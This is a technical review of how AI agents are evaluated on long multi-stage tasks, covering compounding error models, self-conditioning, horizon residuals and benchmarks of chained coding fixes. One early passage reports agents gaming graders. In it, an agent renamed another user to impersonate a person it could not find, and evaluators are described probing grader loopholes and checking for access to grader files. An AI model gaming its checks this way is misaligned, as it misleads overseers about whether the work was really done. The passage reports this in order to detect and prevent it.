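Partial credit may mostly reward easy early work that every strong agent can do. Results from *OSWorld 2.0* support this objection. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both measures, with 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% completion. Benchmark designers respond by giving more weight to important stages or, like Xu and colleagues, by reserving half the score for full completion. These weights reduce the problem but still depend on the designers' judgment. The completion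 rate is more useful to someone who needs finished work.

Another objection is that grading by stages assumes one route to the goal. The subtasks in *Cybench* follow a particular solution, although an unguided agent only has to find the flag. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids the problem by applying about 27 checks per task to the final state, in any order. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives an agent credit for reading the inputs if the final file is correct, even when the grader finds no trace of this in the record. This is fair to an agent that took an unexpected route, but it makes the stage scores less useful for diagnosis.

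Agents can also earn points without doing the work. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to that person's name. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a grader that checks only the stops on a walking route and so would accept a driving route. Its builders look for such loopholes by examining runs and having coding agents write tests that try to exploit the grader. Li and colleagues check successful runs for signs that the agent gained access to the grader's files.

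Such audits can miss loopholes, and the effect of a faulty check depends on how the run is scored. If one check out of 27 is faulty, it can change a partial-credit score only a little, whether it accepts bad work or rejects good work. Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that benefits from a lenient check still has to pass the other 26, but an agent whose good work is wrongly rejected fails the whole task.

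## How much does success fall simply because a task has more stages?

Under all-or-nothing grading, every extra stage is another chance to fail, so the success rate falls with task length even if the later stages are no harder than the first. A short formula gives the size of this effect, and its assumptions indicate what else can change in a long run.

### Multiplying stage success rates

Suppose an agent passes each stage with probability p, its failures are independent, and it never repairs a failed stage. It then passes two stages with probability p × p, and n stages with probability

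P = pⁿ

To find the length at which success falls to a threshold s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% per stage, success falls to 50% at about 69 stages (0.693 ÷ 0.01005). At 99.5%, it takes about 138.

| Success per stage | All twelve library tasks | Stages at which success falls to 80% | Stages at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 2 | 7 |
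| 95% | 54% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 89% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 94% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 223 | 693 |

When errors are rare, the number of stages an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per stage, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising accuracy per stage from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but a benchmark of single stages would show a gain of only half a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

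Peng and colleagues use pⁿ as a null model, which predicts the success rate if length only adds chances to fail. They define the horizon residual as the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success.

### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal stages. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced stages with minutes of human working time. His model gives an agent a constant hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute if it hasn't failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon T₅₀ is the half-life:

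P(t) = (½)^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Doubling a task's duration squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons. At the 80% horizon T₈₀, the formula gives 0.8 = (½)^(T₈₀ ÷ T₅₀), so

T₈₀ ÷ T₅₀ = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. If the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Its 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Toby Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

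The half-life model fits GPT-5 less well. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. That is within METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon, 8 to 65 minutes, so GPT-5's results alone don't refute the half-life model.

METR also reads both horizons from one two-parameter curve fitted to all the results, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The ratio therefore reflects how steeply the fitted curve falls more than how the agent does on 25-minute tasks.

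### Easy tasks, impossible tasks

A mixture of tasks can produce a low ratio even if the hazard is constant within each one. Suppose 11% of tasks at every length are impossible for the agent, and it has a half-life of 2 hours 45 minutes on the rest. Its overall success is

P(t) = 0.89 × (½)^(t ÷ 165 minutes)

This success rate falls to 80% at 25 minutes and to 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes, exactly as GPT-5's does. The impossible tasks account for more than half of the 20% of attempts that fail at the 80% horizon, but less than a quarter of the 50% that fail at the 50% horizon, so they shorten the 80% horizon far more.

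Other mixtures fit equally well. If the half-life is 35 minutes on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the other half, the 80% horizon is again about 25 minutes and the 50% horizon about 2 hours 18 minutes. With six runs per task, about a third of tasks near the 50% horizon would always be solved under this second mixture and a third would never be solved, as METR reports for GPT-5. Under the first mixture, only about 3% would always be solved. The agent would also reach 90% success on 11-minute tasks under the second mixture, but would not reach 90% at any task length under the first.

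Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which relies on a new fit to METR's data. The fit adds a parameter, k, to the decay curve. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

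That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards also produces a k below 1. Ord (2025) raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of METR's type can always come from such a mixture if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 meets that condition. When Zhao simulated such a mixture, the fit gave a k of 0.53.

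Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Zhao compared these chances in METR's data and found signs that, for most leading models, the hazard rises during a task. But in the newer data, this result held for nine of ten leading models across all tasks and for none of the ten when he kept only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts.

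The formula pⁿ also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on a chain of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. These results come from small models doing arithmetic, not agents using tools, but they show that p can fall as n grows. When it does, pⁿ overestimates success if p is measured on short tasks.

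### A test of execution alone

In most agent tasks, a failure may come from a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips can cause failure. The prompt includes a dictionary assigning each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

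One study tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But the share of runs without an error fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Reaching 50% by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn.

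Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and combining the running total with lookup was harder still.

Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. One early error therefore doesn't count against every later turn. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant for these models, as the formula assumes it is.

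### Errors in the model's own history

As such a run goes on, the conversation gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer in their history was correct, which shows the effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when its history contains its own errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

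Self-conditioning cannot explain a run's first error, because the history contains no errors before that point. If one error is enough to fail the task, the success rate depends only on how well the model performs when its history contains no errors. After the first error, self-conditioning lowers partial credit and makes recovery less likely.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context, and the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their previous answers worked less well, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained errors.

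Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. The researchers searched for the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and found 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. If pⁿ held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540.

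Keeping a running total is much simpler than agent work, where there may be several correct plans and a mistake may be easy to undo. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulated household benchmark resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may lack the ability to do anything else.

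### What later models changed

Later tests suggest that reasoning weakens the influence of earlier errors but doesn't always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before answering. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. On 21 problems from a 2025 competition, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six percentage points. A wrong solution to the same problem may influence a model more than a wrong total from an earlier turn, so these results don't contradict those of Sinha and colleagues.

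An agent's mistakes also remain in its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of an action from its effect and finds that correcting only the record can make the agent do worse. In the library project, for example, deleting a failed edit from the conversation would leave the faulty code in place and remove the agent's reason to look for it.

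The newest models often recover from errors. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tests agents on simulated robot tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28 planning episodes that contained an execution error, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105. The assumption that one error ends the task is therefore wrong for these agents. But the errors included malformed code and forbidden commands, which are easier to notice than a wrong number that looks plausible.

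Longer tasks remain harder for recent models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), agents write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to cause the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so part of the drop was due to the harness.

### How recovery bends the curve

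If an agent repairs a share r of its failed stages, its error rate per stage falls from 1 − p to

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

When p is 99%, repairing half of all failures has the same effect as raising p to 99.5%, and the 50% length doubles to 138 stages. A constant repair rate stretches the curve without changing its shape. The curve falls faster if repairs become rarer in longer tasks, as they did in the business tasks of Liu and colleagues. They found that the repair rate dropped from 87.9% to 73.0%, which would cut the 50% length from about 570 stages to 260 if p were 99% before repairs.

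Some errors persist because nothing prompts the model to check them. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number each record in a ledger, without reasoning, and then secretly added 10 to one of its earlier numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. When each message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are less able to correct on their own. If so, p could rise while r falls.

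Recovery also takes time. On difficult web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 44.5% by its 100th action and on 76.5% by its 200th. An agent's actions are therefore not the n stages in pⁿ, since extra actions can repair earlier ones or finish incomplete work.

A harness can include error correction. Under the pⁿ model, an even chance of completing a million steps requires a per-step error rate below one in 1.4 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) achieves such reliability by sampling several answers at each step until one leads the others by k votes. If each sample is right 90% of the time and all wrong samples agree with one another, a seven-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in 4.8 million, and each vote added to the required lead divides that rate by nine. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of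 steps.

Voting works only if the samples fail independently. If a model misreads an instruction in the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only slightly in the running-total task.

Many agents gave up early in Liu and colleagues' largest tasks, and neither pⁿ nor a repair rate describes this behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which often gave up early, completed 78.6% of tasks in the smallest size band and 8.1% in the largest. In one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages and 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls.

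### Correlated failures and unequal stages

Success falls more slowly as stages are added if failures cluster in the same runs. Suppose half of all runs start from a correct reading of the request and pass every stage, while the other half start from a slight misreading and pass each stage with probability 98%. The average success rate per stage is 99%, so pⁿ predicts that 50% of runs will succeed after 69 stages and 25% after 138. In fact 62% and 53% would succeed, because the runs that start from a correct reading never fail. The mixture of easy and hard tasks in METR's data has the same effect.

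Unequal stages within one task have the opposite effect. Suppose agent A always passes eleven of the library's twelve tasks but gets the login right in only one run out of ten. Its average success per task is 92.5%, which would give 0.925¹², or 39%, for the whole system if all the tasks were equally hard. But it completes the system in only 10% of runs, because every run has to pass the login.

The order of the stages also affects how success falls as a task gets longer. If the hard stages come late, success stays high and then drops suddenly, even though the agent has not become less capable. This can happen in a task like Serval's ledger, where the model also had to spot records it had seen before. Its rate of first errors at this rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The late steps included repeats from 150 and 300 steps earlier, which could not occur near the start.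 For repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more after step 200 than before.

Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the stage rates within each task before averaging over tasks. For agent A, this gives 1¹¹ × 0.1, or 10%, which matches its actual success rate.

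## Do agents do worse in a sequence than its separate stages predict?

Agents usually do worse on a task in a sequence than on the same task alone, but their chance of finishing the whole sequence may fall much less. To interpret either drop, evaluators need to know how much failure to expect from the separate stages. A rough estimate of the chance of finishing is pⁿ, where p is the average success rate per stage and n is the number of stages. A better estimate uses the agent's measured success rate at each stage.

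### Predicting the full run

Peng and colleagues propose a comparison in four steps:

1. Divide the task into stages, each with a condition that a grader can check, such as "the integration tests pass".
2. Prepare a checkpoint for each stage and run the agent from it, with the same model, prompt, tools and harness as in the full run.
3. Multiply the stage success rates to predict success on the whole task.
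4. Run the whole task without interruption and compare the result with the prediction.

Evaluators should choose the stages, checkpoints and budgets in advance, and calculate the prediction before they measure the full runs.

Let qᵢ be the agent's chance of passing stage i from a checkpoint where all the earlier stages are complete. The predicted success rate is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If P_observed is the share of uninterrupted runs that succeed, the horizon residual is

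Γ = ln(P_expected ÷ P_observed)

A residual of zero means the separate stages predict the full run exactly. A positive residual means the agent does worse than predicted, and a negative one means it does better, perhaps because it repairs earlier mistakes or reuses what it has learned.

In Peng and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when started from a checkpoint. Its predicted success rate for the full sequence is therefore 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four repairs in 10% of uninterrupted runs, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or 1.41. Of the 90 failures in every 100 runs, 59 would be expected from the stage success rates, and the other 31 need another explanation.

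### Where the shortfall appears

Evaluators can also divide the residual among the stages. Let rᵢ be the chance of passing stage i in an uninterrupted run that has passed every earlier stage. P_observed is the product of these rates, so

Γ = ln(q₁ ÷ r₁) + ln(q₂ ÷ r₂) + … + ln(qₙ ÷ rₙ)

For the four repairs, Peng and colleagues suppose that the terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. These imply the following rates:

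| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success in the full run | Share of the residual | Runs out of 100 that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 65 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 32 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 14 |

The third repair has the largest shortfall, so the developers would look there first, but an earlier repair may have caused it. An agent can pass the tests for the first repair and still break something that only the third one uses, as agent C did with its login. The rate for the fourth repair is uncertain because only 14 runs reached it.

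Scoring a stage only on the runs that reach it can change the apparent reason an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested security agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing results from earlier in a task. Checkpoints showed that in most of its failures, it had never obtained the results it needed to reuse.

### Software milestones

The largest reported gap between separate and continuous work is in *SWE-Milestone*, which has 98 milestones. Leading models scored more than 80% when they started each milestone from the project's correct code, but the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they built on their own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it did the milestones separately and 21.1% when it did them continuously.

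These figures are not yet a horizon residual, because the scores are partial credit and not success rates. Each milestone's score combines recall, the share of required tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that should still pass:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

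An agent that makes all 17 required tests pass but breaks 34 others has a recall of 100%, a precision of 35% and a score of 51%. It would fail the milestone under all-or-nothing grading. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous runs.

The scores are also averages over milestones, whereas calculating a residual requires the chance of completing them all. The seven projects have 14 milestones on average. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each one, multiplying those chances would give it about a 4% chance of finishing the whole project. That prediction can't be compared with an average score of 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that the separate results would first have to be combined along the dependency graph. The builders inferred that graph from each project's history, and another valid solution might have different dependencies.

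Two features of the design affect the size of the gap. If an agent breaks a test early and never repairs it, that one mistake can lower its precision at every later milestone. The high separate scores are also partly deliberate, because the builders had a strong agent attempt each milestone alone and clarified the requirements until leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. This shows that the milestones are solvable, but it also means the separate scores reflect the selection and editing as well as the agents' ability.

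But repeated counting doesn't explain the whole gap. A score above 80% requires a recall of at least 67%, and no agent's average recall in the continuous runs exceeded 57%. The agents therefore completed less of the new work, as well as breaking more of what already worked.

### Chains of bug fixes

*ChainSWE* scores each bug as solved or unsolved, so its results are easier to compare with a prediction. Seven models solved an average of 58.9% of its 304 bugs when they started from corrected code, and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier edits. In both cases, they started a new conversation for each bug. Each model used three methods of managing its context, and accuracy fell in all 21 combinations of model and method.

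The decline grew with each bug in the chain. When GPT-5.5 started from corrected code, it solved 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs, so the later bugs were no harder in themselves. When it started from its own code, it solved 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%.

With full transcripts kept, agents failed to fix 663 second and third bugs when working from their own code. They had fixed 318 of these (48%) when working from corrected code. The builders attribute all 318 failures to the agents' earlier edits, but some may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next from identical code. Repeated runs from the same state would show how often this happens.

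When the builders could trace a failure to one shared file, an earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a bug report by writing a script that reproduced the bug, but it didn't change the faulty file. It then failed to fix the next bug, in the same file, although it had fixed that bug when it started from corrected code.

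Agents do worse on their own code in all the published figures, but the figures are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main results, the gap between corrected and inherited code is 22.4 percentage points. In the appendix, which groups the bugs by the benchmark they came from, the gap is between 2.0 and 9.9 points in every group, and gaps of that size can't average 22.4. The count of 663 failures also fits a smaller gap, because the agents would have failed about 900 times at the success rates given for second and third bugs.

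The residual is small for whole chains, however. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each fix from corrected code. This is an estimate of P_expected, because each bug had its own run from a checkpoint. They completed 17.0% of chains when they continued from their own code, so the residual is ln(20.0 ÷ 17.0) = 0.16. When the conversation also persisted, they completed 16.7%, for a residual of 0.18.

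A chain fails once the agent misses one bug, and most of the extra failures occurred in chains that would have failed anyway, so the drop per bug can be large while the residual is small. The horizon residual therefore misses most of the damage done by a failed stage. It mainly measures whether an agent's work that passed its tests is a worse starting point than the evaluators' own. In these chains, inheriting the agent's code makes little difference to a team that needs every bug fixed, but it hurts a team that can tolerate an occasional missed bug a lot.

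### A robot in a simulated hospital

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests task sequences outside coding. Models direct a simulated robot through hospital chores, each made up of five sub-tasks with no reset between them. In one chore, the robot parks a trolley and then picks up forceps from it, so any error in parking also puts the forceps in the wrong place.

The researchers designed a test of whether each sub-task depends on the one before. A scripted robot completes the earlier sub-task, and they shift the result slightly, within the range that still counts as a pass. If the next sub-task depends on that result, repeating the original movements should fail, while a robot that checks the new position should succeed. They have run this test on only one of the benchmark's 40 links between sub-tasks, using an earlier version of the chore. For the other 39, they have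 only calculations based on assumed measurements.

Three models made a total of 15 runs on three of the ten chores. All 15 runs passed the first sub-task, for which the instructions spelled out the robot's moves. Eight passed the second, four passed the third, and two passed both the fourth and fifth. A constant 50% chance of passing each of the second, third and fourth sub-tasks would give almost the same counts, so they aren't evidence that the chain became harder. Jena and colleagues plan to run the later sub-tasks separately, which would give the missing pass rates for those sub-tasks on their own, but they have no results yet.

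### Separating the possible causes

A positive residual shows that the full run went worse than predicted, but not why. The four main candidates call for different experiments:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work left faults in the environment | Replace the agent's earlier work with correct work | Conversation, instructions and budget |
| The history is long or distracting | Shorten, summarize or clear the conversation | Files and the rest of the environment |
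| The later stages are harder | Match the stages by their success rates from correct checkpoints | Agent, tools and budget per stage |
| The agent lost track of a goal or fact | Repeat it just before the agent needs it | Files and the rest of the conversation |

These causes can also interact. A long conversation may do little harm when the code is correct but help when the code is faulty, because the conversation records what the agent changed. To test this, evaluators need all four combinations of code (corrected or inherited) and conversation (cleared or kept). *ChainSWE* omits the combination of corrected code and a kept conversation, which Froger and colleagues use in sessions of unrelated coding tasks.

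### Damaged state

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that faulty earlier work causes failures. ("Residual" here refers to leftover work, not to the horizon residual.) The researchers had three cheaper models attempt existing benchmark tasks and kept 198 attempts that the models submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Other agents then received the original request and the faulty result, with no sign that the earlier attempt had failed. The same agents also did the tasks from a clean start, so only the starting state differed.

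This table gives the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. Its last two columns cover only the tests that the inherited work failed.

| Model | Tasks solved, clean start | Tasks solved, inherited work | Failing tests passed, clean start | Failing tests passed, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 88.4% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 87.3% | 23.4% |
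| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 84.1% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 77.6% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.8% | 39.1% |

Every agent did worse when it started from inherited work than from a clean start, even though the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The ranking also changed, with Qwen3.8-Flash moving from last with a clean start to second with inherited work.

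The agents looked at the inherited changes but mostly accepted them. When the earlier model had missed a file that the reference solution changes, agents edited that file in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs that started from inherited work, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% of clean runs. No agent discarded the earlier work and started again. GPT-6 Sol was better at noticing faults. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, it identified the defect and tried to repair it but did not fully succeed.

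These drops are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary sequence. The researchers selected only faulty work from failed attempts, and the agents had to finish the same task. In an ordinary sequence, the earlier work may be sound, and a fault in it may not affect the next task. The experiment shows how much faulty work can hurt later performance, but not how often agents leave such work behind.

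### Long history

Evaluators have to keep the environment fixed to isolate the effect of history. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) repeats the tool calls from a successful run until the environment reaches the same state. A new agent then continues with the original instructions but no record of the earlier work. In a coding task, the earlier edits are still in the files, but in a web search, everything the first agent learned was in the deleted conversation, so clearing the history also removes the work.

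Clearing an agent's history can lower its score even if long histories are harmful, because it can also delete reasoning the agent still needs. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning cut its score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest reasoning left the score unchanged. Earlier reasoning mattered most when the agent had not yet saved its conclusions anywhere else. *When to Forget* (2026) changes less of the history. Starting from identical checkpoints, it keeps, summarizes or deletes the record of a failed attempt and leaves the rest in place.

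*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) has the same problem. It tested nine models, most of them small or older, on synthetic tasks. Shortening the context made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But the shorter context also left out some of the models' own earlier work, so the comparison doesn't separate the harm of a long history from the benefit of the information in it.

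In *ChainSWE*, the average share of bugs solved barely changed when the conversation was kept, rising from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. But these histories were fairly short. With full transcripts, the largest context in a chain averaged about 64,000 tokens when the conversation persisted and 48,000 when it didn't, so the result is weak evidence about sessions of several hundred thousand tokens.

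Comparisons without a controlled change are even weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software projects in which none of the 71 runs with a summarized history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have removed something important, or agents that were already struggling may have worked for longer and so filled their context more often.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests the reverse intervention on data analysis, resetting the code environment but keeping the conversation. The reset helped runs that were otherwise going badly and hurt those going well, as one would expect if it cleared both faulty and useful results. But chance alone produces a similar pattern, because an agent that did badly through bad luck will tend to do better in another run, with or without a reset.

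### Harder stages and lost goals

In *ChainSWE*, agents that started from corrected code succeeded more often on bugs later in the chain, so the decline can't be explained by later bugs being harder. Similarly, in *SWE-Milestone*, agents' cumulative score grew at a nearly steady rate when they did the milestones separately, but leveled off in continuous runs. Benchmarks that don't also run the tasks separately can't rule out harder later tasks as the cause of a decline.

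Lost goals are harder to identify. Wang and colleagues count forgotten constraints as a category of failure, but they assign labels after a run has failed, and one run can have several. A label can show that an agent ignored a constraint, but not that a reminder would have saved the run. Reminders did work in Serval's ledger experiment.

The hospital chore with the forceps shows why such a test is necessary. A card in the first picture names the pair that the surgeon wants to keep, and in the next sub-task the robot has to take the other pair. The harness deletes earlier pictures, so a model knows which pair to take only if it wrote the information down. Of six runs that reached this point, two took the wrong pair and one took neither. The two wrong choices look like forgetting, but the models may also have preferred the curved forceps, which made up four of the five pairs picked up. Repeating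 the card's message just before the choice would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Checkpoints that don't fit together

The prediction itself can be wrong. Suppose the evaluators' version of the library system records loans in one table, while the agent's version uses two and passes all the same tests. The checkpoint for the returns stage contains the evaluators' single table, so the agent's success rate from there measures how well it works with a design that never occurs in its own full run. Multiplying that rate by the rates for the other stages combines results from two different systems.

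Evaluators could build later checkpoints from the agent's own successful solutions, but they would then need many more checkpoints. When a task allows several routes, retries or later repairs, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how the agent moves between states instead of just multiplying the stages' success rates.

Checkpoints can also make the separate stages too easy, for example by revealing where a bug is. If each of twelve stages has its own limit of 100 turns, the agent has 1,200 turns in total, while a full run limited to 300 may fail because the agent runs out of turns. Peng and colleagues suggest testing both with equal budgets per stage and with equal total budgets.

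Different reasonable choices of stages and checkpoints could turn a positive residual into a negative one. Peng and colleagues would then draw no conclusion about whether the sequence worsens the agent's performance. They also say their case for the method would be much weaker if such reversals were common, if compatible checkpoints proved too expensive, or if the residual added nothing to ordinary comparisons between separate and continuous runs. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the whole procedure.

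### Shared luck and rare successes

When stages are run separately, luck that would have lasted through a full run also no longer carries over from one stage to the next. In the earlier example of runs that start from a correct or a slightly wrong reading of the request, the average success rate per stage predicts 50% success over 69 stages, but 62% of full runs succeed. The residual is −0.22, even though the agent neither repairs nor learns anything. An effect like this could hide real harm caused by a long history.

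Small success rates make the residual unstable. If evaluators run stage i mᵢ times and the whole task m₀ times, and all the runs are independent, the variance of the residual is approximately

(1 − q₁) ÷ (m₁q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ) ÷ (mₙqₙ) + (1 − P_observed) ÷ (m₀P_observed)

With 100 runs of each stage and 100 full runs, the residual for the four repairs is 1.41, with a variance of 0.10 and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. The full runs contribute nine-tenths of that variance. If only one full run in 100 succeeded, the residual would be 3.7, with an interval from about 1.8 to 5.7. A second success would lower that estimate by 0.69, and with no successes it would be infinite.

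A very low prediction is just as uninformative. If the stages correctly predict a 1% success rate, there is still a 37% chance that 100 full runs will all fail.

The variance formula also fails when runs share tasks or random seeds. Peng and colleagues warn that it then understates the uncertainty, which is true if the errors in the stage rates tend to go in the same direction. But if the separate and full runs use the same unusually easy tasks, both success rates will be too high and the errors will partly cancel in the ratio, so the formula will overstate the uncertainty. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's separate and full runs together, and recalculating the residual each time. This works in both cases.

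## What changes when unrelated tasks share one session?

When the tasks in a session are unrelated, evaluators can compare each one directly with the same task run from a fresh start. Froger and colleagues did this with three leading models. Two did almost as well in long sessions as on separate tasks, and the third scored about six percentage points lower. All three worked differently in a session, and their results usually varied more from run to run.

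### The same tasks with and without a reset

Let sₜ be an agent's success rate on task t from a fresh start, and cₜ its success rate on the same task within a session. The effect of the session is

gap = average of (cₜ − sₜ) over all tasks

A hard task lowers the success rate both in a shared session and on its own, so its difficulty largely cancels out when the two rates are compared. In a dependent sequence such as *ChainSWE*, the gap between the rates would also include the effect of code inherited from earlier tasks.

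Froger and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The researchers grouped 160 search tasks and 95 execution tasks, which change something on the phone, into 20 sessions of 4 to 20 tasks. The conversation, notes, files and state of the phone carried over from one task to the next. They also used 420 coding tasks from 11 projects in SWE-Bench Pro, with up to 40 tasks in a session, and restored the correct code before each task.

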